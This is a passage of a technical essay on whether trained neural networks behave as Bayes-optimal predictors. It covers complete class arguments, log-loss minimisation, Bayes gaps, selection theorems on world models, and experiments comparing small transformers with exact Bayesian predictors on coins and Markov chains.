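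In *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, Mangalam (2025) repeats the charge, citing experiments on how people combine sight and touch. Modellers typically infer the priors and likelihoods in such experiments from the behaviour they are trying to explain. But Mangalam allows that some tightly constrained models may have firmer support, and names results that would count against the theory. One is a persistent departure from the Bayes-optimal answer in a task with explicit priors and likelihoods, if noise, shortcuts and approximation cannot explain it. This standard seems right to me for networks too, because it requires a prior that was not inferred from the behaviour.

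Even a prior that passed such a test might not describe what happens inside the system. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* treats this as impossible to check for the systems it studies, because their internal states are inaccessible by definition. It is easier to study in artificial networks, since researchers can record every internal value while the network runs.

### Restrictions that rule something out

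We can make the claim testable by limiting which losses, states and priors may justify a policy. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that a coin's next flip will land heads, and the loss is squared error. Any forecasting rule is still Bayes if any process can be a state, so we also require the flips to be independent, with a constant chance of heads θ.

These two requirements rule out forecasts that fall after a head. Before the first flip, the forecast is the average of θ under the prior. After one head, it is the average of θ² divided by the average of θ, which is never lower because the average of a square is at least the square of the average. Forecasts also can't depend on the order of the flips, as long as the prior gives those flips a positive probability. If the states included drawing cards from a deck without replacement, forecasts that fall after a red card would be reasonable,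 since each red card drawn leaves fewer red ones.

Limiting the states can also rule out good forecasters, such as the simple rule that beats every Bayesian mixture in Ryabko's example. *Things Bayes can't do* (2016) had already proved that such cases exist.

Full support rules out always forecasting 50%, which requires a prior that is certain the coin is fair, but it still allows a very stubborn forecaster. Suppose a forecaster puts all but a millionth of its prior probability on a fair coin and spreads the rest uniformly over all values of θ. After 20 heads in a row, its forecast for heads is still only 52%. After 30 it is 96%. This forecaster eventually learns because the flips keep coming whatever it predicts, but an agent with a dogmatic prior may never learn, because it avoids the actions that would test its belief.

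A statistician who minimizes the worst-case risk gives a Bayes estimate for every number of flips, each time with a full-support prior, but the prior changes with the number of flips. Requiring one prior across many tasks rules this statistician out. We can detect the change only by comparing the statistician's estimates for different numbers of flips.

We could also allow only simple priors, such as those equivalent to having already seen the same number a of heads and of tails, where a is positive. The forecast after h heads in n flips is then (h + a)/(n + 2a). If someone forecasts 2/3 after a single head, a must be 1, so the forecast must be 3/4 after two heads and 6/34 after 5 heads in 32 flips. Any other answer would show that the forecaster is not Bayes for any of these priors. This restriction rules out the stubborn forecaster, whose forecasts do not fit the formula for any a.

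| Forecasts | A prior that justifies them | What rules them out |
|---|---|---|
| Fall after each head | Certain that each head makes another less likely | Independent flips with constant θ |
| Always 50% | Certain that the coin is fair | Full support |
| Lowest worst-case risk for each number of flips | A different one for each number of flips | One prior across tasks |
| 52% after 20 heads in a row, 96% after 30 | All but a millionth on a fair coin | Simple priors of the form above |
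| (h + 1)/(n + 2) | Uniform | None of these |

Simplicity is harder to define for agents that act in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter measure it by the length of the program needed to turn an ordinary prior into a dogmatic one. Apart from a constant, this is about the length of a description of the policy and of the threshold below which the agent stops following it. A dogma is therefore complicated if its policy is, but a dogma about doing nothing is simple. The lengths also depend on the programming language, so if we require simple priors, we still have to choose a language.

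The strictest option is to specify the prior before looking at the behaviour. Then only one forecast is correct after each sequence of flips that the prior allows. For a trained network, the obvious prior is the distribution that generated its training data.

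## What training selects for

Premise 2 is that optimization removes dominated policies. However, training lowers the average loss over the training data rather than comparing policies state by state. That average is the Bayes risk for one prior, the training prior.

Suppose a network has to name the coin in the box after one flip, and the box holds the 80% coin in 90% of the training examples. Guessing based on the flip has an average loss of 0.2. Always guessing the 80% coin has an average loss of 0.1, so training favours it. Both policies are non-dominated, so dominance doesn't explain why training would replace the first with the second.

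Training selects against a dominated policy only if the training data include a state in which the dominating policy does better. A network trained only on the two-headed coin could still answer "two-headed" after seeing tails.

### The minimum of the log loss

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, derive what minimizes the average log loss when each training sequence comes from a hidden task. A random draw from the training prior P(θ) picks the task θ, which then generates a sequence x with probability P(x | θ). The network sees the sequence but not the task. Let Q(x) be the product of the probabilities it gives to the successive tokens. Its total log loss on the sequence is −log Q(x), and its expected loss is

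Σ_θ P(θ) Σₓ P(x | θ) [−log Q(x)].

This is a Bayes risk in which the tasks are the states. The loss depends on the sequence but not directly on θ, so we can add up over the tasks first. Let P(x) = Σ_θ P(θ) P(x | θ) be the overall probability of a sequence. The expected loss is then −Σₓ P(x) log Q(x), which we can split into two parts:

−Σₓ P(x) log P(x) + Σₓ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)].

The first part is the entropy of the data, which is the same for every network. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of Q from P, which is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over sequences x drawn from P.

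The KL divergence is never negative. Since log r is at most r − 1 for every positive r, the average of log [Q(x)/P(x)] is at most the average of Q(x)/P(x) − 1. That average cannot exceed zero, because the probabilities Q(x) sum to at most one. The divergence is zero only if Q and P agree on every sequence, so the expected loss reaches its minimum, the entropy, only when Q = P.

A network that matches P on whole sequences also matches it on each next token. Write x₍<t₎ for the tokens before position t. Dividing the probability of the first t tokens by that of the first t − 1 gives

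P(xₜ | x₍<t₎) = Σ_θ P(θ | x₍<t₎) P(xₜ | θ, x₍<t₎),

which is the posterior predictive. The network doesn't have to apply Bayes' rule to arrive at it. If θ is uniform, then among all training sequences with 5 heads in the first 32 flips, the next flip lands heads in 6/34 of the cases. A network that learns this frequency has learned the Bayesian forecast. In the terminology of Ortega, Wang and colleagues, Bayes' rule has already filtered the data.

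The KL divergence is also a sum over positions. Each term is the divergence between the posterior predictive and the network's forecast, averaged over contexts according to their probability. Suppose θ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability and each sequence has two flips. The posterior predictive for heads is 50% at first and 68% after one head. A network that always forecasts 50% has no excess loss on the first flip. On the second, its expected excess loss is 0.68 log₂(0.68/0.5) + 0.32 log₂(0.32/0.5), or about 0.096 bits.

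The amount by which a network's expected loss exceeds the minimum is its Bayes regret under the training prior, so a network whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum is ε-Bayes for that prior. This derivation does not use dominance or a separating hyperplane, and it does not require mixtures of policies to be available. Even if a class of networks is too small to contain all its mixtures, the network with the lowest training loss is by definition the best in the class for the training prior.

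### What the minimum leaves open

The result shows which forecasts are best, but not that the network must represent θ. Suppose an urn holds one red and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After h red balls in n draws, the chance of red is (h + 1)/(n + 2), the same as the chance of heads after h heads in n flips of a coin with a uniform prior on θ. Any given sequence has the same probability under both procedures, although the urn procedure never picks a θ. The optimal forecasts are therefore the same whichever procedure generated the training data, so they cannot establish premise 3.

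How much of the posterior matters also depends on the loss. Under squared error, the best prediction is the posterior mean, so the network can ignore the rest of the posterior. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) illustrates this with a regression problem that has two unknown coefficients. After one observation, two different priors lead to posteriors with the same mean, (0.5, 0.5). For a new input, the forecast distribution has one peak under the first posterior and two under the second, but the best point prediction is the same. Under log loss on the full distribution, the best forecasts would differ.

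Some researchers choose a loss that yields the posterior summaries they need. In *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?*, Yan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train a transformer to estimate quantities such as the average effect of a treatment. Their loss takes an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty, and they prove that the posterior mean and covariance minimize it. The transformer learns this mean and covariance from simulated datasets labelled only with the true value of the quantity.

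### What keeps a network from the minimum

Aswadi and colleagues state that a transformer's predictions would equal the posterior predictive distribution given sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization. Real training does not fully meet any of these conditions.

The capacity a network needs depends on the task. There are about 4.3 billion possible sequences of 32 coin flips, but the Bayesian forecast depends only on the number of heads, which has 33 possible values. Ortega, Wang and colleagues point out that without such regularities, the number of cases a network must distinguish can grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

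Training on finite data can change which predictor has the lowest loss. If a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of sequences, the predictor with the lowest loss on that set assigns each sequence a probability equal to its frequency in the set, and assigns zero to all other sequences. This predictor is also Bayesian, but its prior covers only the sequences in the set. When it sees an opening that occurs in only one of them, it predicts the rest of that sequence with certainty. Aswadi and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by generating new sequences for every training step.

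Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, separate what training can improve from what it cannot. In their setting, a prompt contains several examples of an unknown function and a new input, and the network predicts the function's value there. Under squared error,

expected error = Bayes gap + posterior variance.

The network's average squared error is the sum of the average posterior variance and the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains after the examples in the prompt, and the Bayes gap is the average squared difference between the network's prediction and the posterior mean. To derive this, we write the error as the true value minus the posterior mean, plus the posterior mean minus the prediction, and then square it. The cross term averages to zero because, given the prompt, the average difference between the true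 value and the posterior mean is zero.

For the coin with a uniform prior, the posterior variance of θ after 5 heads in 32 flips is about 0.00415. A network that estimates θ by the raw frequency, 5/32, instead of the posterior mean, 6/34, has a gap of about 0.00041 for this input. Most of its expected error would remain even if it gave the exact Bayesian answer. A network can therefore make large errors and still be Bayesian, and only the gap measures how far it departs from the Bayes policy.

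Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper limit on the gap for a simplified transformer that gives every example in the prompt equal weight. Apart from constants and logarithms, the limit is

m^(−2α/d) + m/(pN) + 1/N,

where m is the number of features the network computes, N the number of training prompts and p the number of examples in each. The number d is the dimension of a single example, and α, which is at most 1, describes how smoothly the Bayesian prediction varies with the prompt. The first term is the error from limited capacity, and the other two come from finite data. Adding features reduces the first term but increases the second. Longer prompts help only up to a point, because the term 1/N depends on how many tasks the network has seen.

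The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the training loss, so the limit has no term for imperfect optimization. Yan and colleagues include such a term in their analysis, as a tolerance for how far the training loss can be above its minimum. Neither result shows that gradient descent will get that close to the minimum.

To measure the gap, Wakayama and Suzuki trained a GPT-2-style transformer on a mixture of linear and non-linear regression tasks for which they could calculate the exact posterior mean. The gap generally shrank as either N or p increased. A formula with terms for pN and N accounted for 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while formulas with only N or only p accounted for 3% and 2%. This comparison is biased towards the first formula, because the pooled measurements varied both quantities and that formula has an extra parameter. Wakayama and Suzuki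 take the fit as support for the general pattern but not the exact exponents.

Nobody can measure a language model's excess loss on ordinary text, because nobody knows the text's entropy. If the model's average loss on that text falls, its excess loss falls by the same amount, but we can't tell how much remains.

### Inputs that training rarely or never produces

The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs, so a network can be far from Bayesian in a rare context while barely increasing its expected loss. Suppose θ is again 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. About one sequence in 9,000 has exactly 16 heads in its first 32 flips. After such a sequence, the posterior predictive probability of heads on the next flip is 50%. A network that forecasts 90% has an excess loss of about 0.74 bits in that context, but this adds only 0.00008 bits to its expected loss on that flip, averaged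 over all sequences.

If a context never occurs in training, it has zero weight in the loss, so the loss doesn't constrain the forecast there. If the training prior also gives the context zero probability, Bayes' rule doesn't supply a right answer either. Ortega, Wang and colleagues note that what the network does with such inputs depends on how it generalizes, and they single out sequences longer than those in training. The generalization may well be good. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) used 20-step episodes to train recurrent networks, which read input one step at a time and carry a memory forward. In the paper's examples, the networks still closely matched the Bayes-optimal answer when episodes continued to step 30. But the training loss would have been the same if they had failed after step 20.

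If the network is smooth, small changes in the inputs can do only limited harm. Wakayama and Suzuki consider prompts whose inputs follow a different distribution from those in training, while the tasks stay the same. They prove that the Bayes gap can grow at most in proportion to the Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions of prompts, which is the least average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The constant of proportionality depends on how sharply the network's output and the Bayesian prediction can change with the prompt. For prompts far from the training data, the bound is too loose to be useful.

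A policy with low average loss can also do badly in particular states. Yan and colleagues prove that their transformer's estimates are efficient, meaning about as precise as the data allow, for nearly all populations. Their proof requires a number of simulated training datasets that grows roughly with the square of the prior's complexity. To guarantee efficiency for one fixed population, no matter which approximate minimum training finds, that number must grow exponentially. Dominance depends on how policies perform in every state, so a network with low average loss could still be dominated by another policy.

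### When a predictor has to act

A network can predict an expert's actions exactly as Bayes' rule requires and still choose badly when it acts in the expert's place. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. A model learns to predict which box the expert opens and what comes out of it.

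The model's probabilities are correct when the expert acts. Before the expert opens a box, the model gives each box a probability of 50%. Once the expert opens box 1, the model predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. Suppose the model now chooses for itself by sampling from its forecast of the expert's action, and picks box 1. If it treats this choice like any other action in its input, it again predicts the prize with certainty, although the choice was random and the true chance is still 50%.

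The error can persist over many rounds. In another example from the paper, a player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best machine pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose a model that imitates this expert happens to pick machine 3 and wins nothing.

A loss is a third as likely if machine 3 is the best as if another machine is, so the loss alone would lower the model's probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to about 8%. But if the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it multiplies the odds by six, because the expert picks a machine six times as often when it is the best. The combined factor is two, so the probability rises to 33% after a loss.

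Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues ran each version three times, with 20 rounds per run. In one of the runs that counted choices as evidence, the model picked machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds and won five times, although machine 1 was the best. In the runs that used only outcomes, the model picked the best machine in 14 of the 15 rounds that made up the last five of each run. Three short runs of each version are only an illustration, but the calculation above explains the difference.

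The remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, which carry no information about what was true before them, so that the model learns from the consequences of its actions but not from having chosen them. To train a network to do this, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues let it act and then penalize it for giving low probability to the action the expert would have taken in the same position. This requires an expert who is available during training. Their paper describes the problem as open when there are only recordings of experts who knew things that the recordings leave out.

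Language models continue text that they have partly written themselves. In human text, a confident statement is some evidence that its author knows the answer, but in the model's own output it may be the result of a random draw. According to the paper, treating the model's statements like human ones should do little harm when the rest of the input makes the hidden facts clear, and none when nothing relevant is hidden. The problem comes from using predictions of what experts would write to generate the model's own text. The model can still be the Bayes policy for predicting experts.

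Even with this correction, imitation doesn't maximize reward. A model that updates only on outcomes and then samples the expert's action is using Thompson sampling, which draws one hypothesis from the posterior and acts as if it were true. Suppose one round remains, and one of two machines has a 70% chance of being the better one. If the expert always picks the better machine, Thompson sampling picks it with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 58%. Choosing the more probable machine would succeed 70% of the time.

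### Training on reward across many tasks

If the training loss is the negative of the reward, the average loss over tasks is again a Bayes risk, and the policy that minimizes it has the highest expected reward under the training prior. That policy explores as much as is worthwhile in the time available. The network chooses its own actions during training, so a network that treated them as an expert's would get less reward, and training would reduce that tendency. Mikulik and colleagues trained networks this way on slot machines with randomly drawn payout rates, and the networks earned almost the same reward as the Bayes-optimal policy.

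Training on reward is harder than training on prediction because the policy affects which situations arise. A network that stops trying a machine early in training gets no further feedback on that machine. Ortega, Wang and colleagues therefore suggest starting with nearly random actions and gradually reducing the randomness, so that the network can estimate the value of many courses of action before it settles on one.

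### What low regret forces

Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, asks what internal structure an agent must have if it performs well on average. The paper's theorems belong to the programme of selection theorems that Wentworth proposed, but their premise is low average regret rather than non-dominance. Regret here is 1 − V/V*, where V is the agent's success rate and V* is the best possible success rate.

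The main tool is a lemma about bets. An agent bets on whether an event will happen, and it wins if it is right. Let the margin m be the distance between the event's probability and one half. The better bet wins with probability 1/2 + m and the worse one with probability 1/2 − m. If the agent picks the worse bet with probability w, its success rate falls short of the best by 2mw. Dividing by the best success rate gives

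regret = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

With a margin of 0.25, the better bet wins 75% of the time and the fraction 4m/(1 + 2m) is 2/3, so a regret of 0.05 gives w = 0.05 ÷ (2/3) = 7.5%. As a check, an agent that picks the worse bet 7.5% of the time wins 0.925 × 0.75 + 0.075 × 0.25 = 71.25% of the time, which is 95% of 75%. A larger margin allows fewer wrong choices for the same regret, so w is at most 7.5% for all margins of at least 0.25.

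The lemma puts almost no constraint on an agent's choices when bets are close to even. With a margin of 0.01, an agent that always picked the worse bet would have a regret of only about 0.04. When regret is averaged over many bets, the limit on how often the agent can be wrong also depends on how many of the bets have a large margin. If only half the bets have a margin of at least 0.25 and the average regret over all bets is 0.05, the agent may be wrong on up to 15% of that half.

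Nayebi uses this lemma to prove a theorem about memory, meaning whatever the agent retains of its history when it chooses a bet. Suppose θ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability, and compare the histories HHHHT and TTTTT, which both end in tails. The next flip has about a 79% chance of landing heads after HHHHT and about a 20% chance after TTTTT, so the right bets are opposite and both margins exceed 0.25.

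An agent that remembers only the last flip must bet on heads with the same probability q after HHHHT as after TTTTT. It is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first case and q in the second, an average of one half whatever q is. Its average regret on this pair of histories is therefore at least half of 2/3, or 1/3. If an agent's average regret over pairs of histories is lower than such errors would force it to be, its memory must distinguish at least some histories that call for opposite bets.

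An agent can have low regret without using Bayes' rule. If every bet is on the next flip of one of these two coins, the best bet depends only on whether there have been more heads than tails. An agent that retained only this fact would always bet correctly without representing the probability of either coin. Nayebi also proves that even perfect betting need not reveal the probabilities, because some environments have different underlying probabilities but the same best answer to every bet.

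We can learn more by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and repeating this with K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced. The point at which the agent switches to the lottery gives a rough estimate of the probability it acts on. Nayebi proves that the average squared error of this estimate is at most twice the average regret plus 1/(4K²). With ten lotteries and an average regret of 0.01, the limit is 0.0225, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.15.

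Tests of this kind can't force an agent to keep a distinction that none of the tasks depend on, as Nayebi acknowledges. But if the tasks alternate between two regimes that call for opposite bets, the agent must keep track of the regime. Nayebi compares such lasting internal variables to building blocks of emotion, but the proof requires only that the agent's memory differ when the right bet differs. The theorems also assume low regret, so whether training achieves it is a separate question.

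### Recovering a model of the world

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, had proved a related result under stronger assumptions. Their agent sees the full state of its environment and never randomizes. For every goal up to a certain length, its probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They show that the agent's choices then approximately determine the environment's transition probabilities, which are how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

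The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose we want to know how often pressing a button opens a door. We ask the agent to press it 100 times and to commit, by its first action, to the door opening either at most k times or more than k times. If the true probability is 30%, a good agent commits to "more than k" when k is small and switches to "at most k" near k = 30. We can therefore estimate the probability from the value of k at which the agent switches.

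For a transition probability of 30%, goals of up to 101 steps and δ = 0.5, the theorem limits the error to about 0.09, and the limit shrinks as the goals get longer. The paper also proves that an agent optimal only for goals about the next state need not contain a model of the transition probabilities, and that its choices give no useful limits on them.

An agent that fails completely on some goals violates the theorem's assumption. Richens and colleagues tested such agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Nayebi later proved that low average regret is enough, but in that theorem longer goals cannot push the guaranteed error below the average regret. In the earlier theorem, longer goals can make the guaranteed error as small as we like for any δ below 1.

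*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the earlier result to agents that randomize, provided δ is below one half. At one half, an agent could toss a coin for every either-or goal, and its choices would reveal nothing. The result also covers agents that see only part of their environment, but the goals must still refer to the environment's true state. An agent can achieve these goals by wandering at random after its first action, and it may succeed without noticing. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

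| Result | Performance assumed | What the agent sees | What its choices must reflect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Near the best on every goal, without randomizing | Everything | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | More than half the best on every goal | Possibly only part, with goals about the true state | Transition probabilities |
| Nayebi | Low regret on average | Everything | Transition probabilities |
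| Nayebi | Low regret on average | Only part | Differences between histories that call for opposite bets |

These results avoid a weakness of the complete class theorem. Richens and colleagues point out that theorems which derive beliefs from consistent preferences can assign a world model even to an agent that acts at random. Such a model need not match the real environment, just as a prior that justifies a policy need not have produced it. Richens and colleagues assume that the agent succeeds in the real environment, so the model they recover has to match that environment.

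But transition probabilities describe a single environment, not a prior over many, and an agent could have learned them during training without ever revising them afterwards. The recovery proofs don't establish whether the agent uses such a model to plan. Of the results in the table, Nayebi's theorem about memory comes closest to showing that an agent must update, because it requires the agent's internal state to change with the evidence whenever the evidence reverses which side of a bet is clearly better.

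## Small networks that match the Bayes-optimal predictor

An experimenter who chooses the training prior can sometimes calculate the posterior predictive exactly, which gives the best forecast for every input. After training, the experimenter fixes the network's weights and runs the network and the exact Bayesian predictor on the same new sequences. The network's gap is its average log loss minus the Bayesian predictor's. If the new sequences come from the training prior, this gap is the network's Bayes regret.

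The exact predictor knows the prior but not the hidden θ, so its loss is higher than that of a forecaster who knows θ. This excess loss usually falls as the sequence gets longer, because the tokens carry information about θ. The network also has an excess loss, and the gap between the network and the exact predictor is the difference between their excess losses.

Feder and Urbanke trace the approach to several earlier papers. In 2021 Sang Michael Xie and colleagues modelled the training text of language models as a mixture of hidden concepts, and explained in-context learning as inference about the concept behind the prompt. Their guarantees are asymptotic and cover an artificial kind of text. In the same year Samuel Müller and colleagues trained networks on samples from a chosen prior to output that prior's posterior predictive. TabPFN, which makes predictions from small tables of data,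 is built this way. In 2023 Madhur Panwar and colleagues compared transformers with exact Bayesian predictors on regression problems. Sufficiently capable transformers followed the Bayesian predictor on both single families of functions and mixtures of families, but departed from it on functions outside the families they had trained on.

### Six sources with a known optimum

Feder and Urbanke use six sources, which are random processes that generate sequences. The simplest are the coins described earlier. Each coin network has two layers and about 117,000 weights, and was trained on 1.28 million sequences. On new sequences from each network's training prior, the gap from the Bayes-optimal predictor, summed over 256 predictions, was 0.0017 bits for the network trained on 20% and 80% coins and −0.0002 bits for the one trained on the uniform prior. Both gaps have standard errors of about 0.0014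 bits, so neither is clearly different from zero.

The networks also gained about as much from a more specific prior as the exact predictors did. On the same sequences from 20% and 80% coins, the loss over 256 predictions was 2.293 bits lower for the network trained on those two coins than for the network trained on the uniform prior. The difference between the two exact predictors was 2.290 bits.

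Coins are an easy case because the forecast depends only on the numbers of heads and tails. The other sources are Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next token depend only on the current token. These probabilities form a table with one row for each current token. Many earlier studies drew the rows independently, so a network could learn about each row separately. Feder and Urbanke link the rows, so that what follows one token gives information about what follows another.

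In one data source, each of the 64 tokens stands for a pair of numbers from 1 to 8, and the two numbers follow separate Markov chains. A predictor that uses this structure has to learn two 8-by-8 tables with 112 free probabilities in total, while one that treats the tokens as unrelated has to learn a 64-by-64 table with 4,032. A harder version has 16 tokens, each standing for a pair whose first number is 1 or 2 and whose second is from 1 to 8. The assignment of tokens to pairs changes with every sequence, so the network has to infer it from the input.

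Another source has 64 tokens, and within each sequence all rows favour the same ones. The favoured tokens change from one sequence to the next. A setting called depth controls how much each row departs from this common tendency. At depth 0 all rows are identical, and at greater depths each row concentrates on a few tokens of its own. A control source is similar but has no favoured tokens. In the last condition, each sequence comes from one of the three 64-token sources, and the network has to infer which one.

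The exact predictors can take a lot of computation. With hidden pairs, the predictor averages over 259,459,200 ways to assign the tokens. With a common tendency, the longer sequences require numerical sampling, with checks that keep the error well below the differences of interest.

The networks with two, four and eight layers have about 0.5, 3.5 and 26 million weights, respectively. The table gives the largest gap per token at any tested sequence length, with a second value where there were two training runs.

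| Source | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Known pairs | 2 layers: 0.124 | 4 layers: 0.044, 0.049 |
| Hidden pairs | 2 layers: 0.13, 0.13 | 8 layers: 0.025, 0.022 |
| Common tendency | 2 layers: 0.217, 0.220 | 8 layers: 0.007, 0.005 |
| No common tendency | 2 layers: 0.087 | 4 layers: 0.037, 0.041 |
| One of three sources (first four tokens only) | 2 layers: 0.020, 0.019 | 4 layers: 0.008, 0.007 |

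The gaps are often much smaller late in a sequence. With known pairs, even the two-layer network was within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor after 1,024 tokens.

With hidden pairs, the two-layer networks' gaps to the exact predictor were still about 0.1 bits after 1,024 tokens. At that point, the exact predictor's excess loss from ignorance was 0.038 bits, and the networks' excess losses were 0.143 and 0.134 bits. The networks did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignores the pairs and treats the 16 tokens as a single chain with independent rows, which had an excess loss of 0.124 bits. Training the networks on four times as many sequences lowered their excess losses only to 0.128 and 0.120 bits.

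Eight-layer networks trained on that larger number of sequences reached 0.0402 and 0.0397 bits, close to the optimum. They were also wider and followed a different training schedule, so we can't credit the extra layers alone. After the same amount of training, four-layer networks ended at 0.107 and 0.056 bits in two runs. The first network was evidently large enough to do better, so limited capacity isn't the only thing that keeps a network from the optimum.

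The eight-layer networks had their largest gaps after 256 tokens. Feder and Urbanke suggest that averaging over the possible assignments matters most at this point, because many assignments have been ruled out but more than one is still plausible. Over all 1,024 predictions, the gaps add up to 9.6 and 8.5 bits. The exact predictor loses 27.5 bits over the same predictions because it doesn't know the assignment.

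### Four tests beyond the learning curve

Training directly rewards a small gap on sequences from the training prior. Feder and Urbanke also used the exact predictor to derive how a network should respond in four more specific tests, then measured its responses with the weights fixed.

The first test uses the network trained on known pairs. It swaps the 64 token labels at random and keeps the swap fixed throughout the sequence. At the depth of four used here, a forecaster who knew the source would lose about 3.1 bits per token, with or without the swap. But the exact Bayesian predictor is certain that each token stands for its usual pair and that the two numbers follow separate chains. After the swap they don't, and no amount of data can change the predictor's mind. It can learn only how each number depends on its own previous value, so its cost of ignorance never falls to zero. If (U, V)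 is the current pair and (U′, V′) the next, the cost approaches

H(U′ | U) + H(V′ | V) − H(U′, V′ | U, V),

where H is the entropy that remains once we know what stands after the bar. This is the information that two separate chains cannot use.

The formula gives 2.237 bits for infinitely long sequences. After 1,024 tokens, the exact predictor's penalty was 2.299 bits and the two-layer network's was 2.309. Both therefore had a loss of about 5.4 bits per token, compared with 6 for a uniform guess. After only 32 tokens, the networks matched the exact predictor less closely, with gaps of 0.209 bits for the two-layer network and about 0.062 bits for the four-layer networks.

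In the second test, one or both of the numbers in each pair start to follow a new table of probabilities after 256 tokens. The exact predictor is built for tables that never change, so it keeps averaging over old and new tokens. Because it treats the two numbers separately, two new tables should raise its loss by exactly twice as much as one. After 1,024 tokens, one new table had raised the network's loss by 0.1725 bits. Doubling that gives 0.345 bits, and the measured increase with two new tables was 0.350 bits.

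Any predictor that treats the two numbers separately and in the same way would show this doubling, so it is evidence that the network keeps the numbers apart, but not that its forecasts are Bayesian. A direct comparison is the loss due to ignorance after both tables changed, which was 0.416 bits for the network and 0.417 bits for the exact predictor.

Agreement in these two tests is stronger evidence than a small gap on ordinary sequences, because the test sequences are so improbable under the training prior that the network almost never trained on anything like them. The training loss therefore barely constrained its forecasts there. The exact predictor is also no longer the best one on these sequences, so a network could have adapted to the swapped labels or the new tables faster. This network made the same large errors as the exact predictor, which suggests that it had learned the same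 assumptions.

The other two tests stay within the training distribution but measure only particular forecasts. One covers forecasts made right after a token appears for the first time in a sequence, when the input contains no example of what follows it. If the source has a common tendency, the rest of the sequence still helps. At depth 1 after 64 tokens, the exact predictor's loss was 0.799 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, and an eight-layer network's was 0.793 bits lower. In the control source, nothing in the sequence helps, and the network's loss was within 0.0005 bits of a uniform guess. Counting how often each token has occurred is not enough to explain the network's performance. At depth 8, the loss of a predictor based on such counts was 0.211 bits higher than the exact predictor's, while the network's was 0.012 bits higher.

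The last test measures when it helps to expect a token to be followed by whatever followed it before. Feder and Urbanke trained a second network on the same sequences with every token after the first shuffled, so that it could learn only from token frequencies. At depth 0, the order carries no information, and the network trained on ordered sequences did slightly worse than the one trained on shuffled sequences. At depth 3 after 64 tokens, the network trained on ordered sequences did better by 0.263 bits. The exact predictor's advantage over a Bayesian predictor limited to frequencies was 0.262 bits.

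Networks can differ from the exact predictor outside the training distribution. Feder and Urbanke tested the coin networks on a coin whose chance of heads is 20% for 128 flips and 80% afterwards. If the prior allows only 20% and 80% coins, the exact forecast stays near 20% until there have been almost as many heads as tails, which takes about 128 more flips. The network trained on that prior switched sooner. After 228 flips, its loss was 0.174 bits lower than the exact predictor's.

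The likely reason is that long sequences with almost as many heads as tails were extremely rare in its training. Such sequences are common under the uniform prior, and the network trained on that prior stayed within 0.009 bits of the exact predictor for that prior throughout the same test.

### Recovering a prior from continuations

Two predictors can give the same forecast for a coin's next flip but imply different beliefs about the coin. A 50% forecast of heads is right for someone certain that the coin is fair, and also for someone who thinks its chance of heads is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. After one head, the first person still forecasts 50%, while the second forecasts 68%.

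Aswadi and colleagues use such differences to work out what a network's forecasts imply about θ. Their method, predictive Monte Carlo, comes from statistics and requires no access to the network's internal values. They have the network forecast the next flip, draw a result at random from that forecast, and add it to the input for the next forecast. In a long enough continuation, the share of heads settles near some value, which counts as one draw of θ. Many continuations give a distribution. The values would all be near 50% for the person who is certain that the coin is fair, while for the other person about half would be near 20% and half near 80%.

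A network's continuations of an input give its implied posterior, and its continuations of an empty input give its implied prior. Aswadi and colleagues used this method on a transformer trained on coins with a uniform prior. The implied prior was close to uniform, and the implied posterior after 5 heads and 27 tails was close to the correct one.

They then trained transformers on draws from urns, on regression problems and on Markov chains. In each case the training prior covered only a few tasks, such as eight urns. The implied priors matched those few tasks, and the implied posteriors were correct for inputs from the training distribution, though the match was less clear for Markov chains. (With many more training tasks the results change, an effect known as the task-diversity threshold.)

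For regression inputs from outside the training distribution, the implied posterior matched neither the posterior for the training tasks nor the posterior for the wider prior those tasks came from. Aswadi and colleagues could not tell whether the network really departed from both or the method had failed. For coins, the method is valid if the network's forecasts are exchangeable, meaning they give the same probability to the same flips in any order. Approximate exchangeability can be enough, but nobody knows how to verify even that for a trained transformer.

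Because the experimenters chose the training priors in advance, the match is a real test, but only of behaviour. Aswadi and colleagues describe the method as showing which beliefs a network has internalized, yet it would also assign a uniform prior to the urn from the section on training, although nothing in the urn represents θ. The urn starts with one red and one blue ball and gains a ball of the drawn colour after each draw, so over many draws the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

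### What happens inside the network

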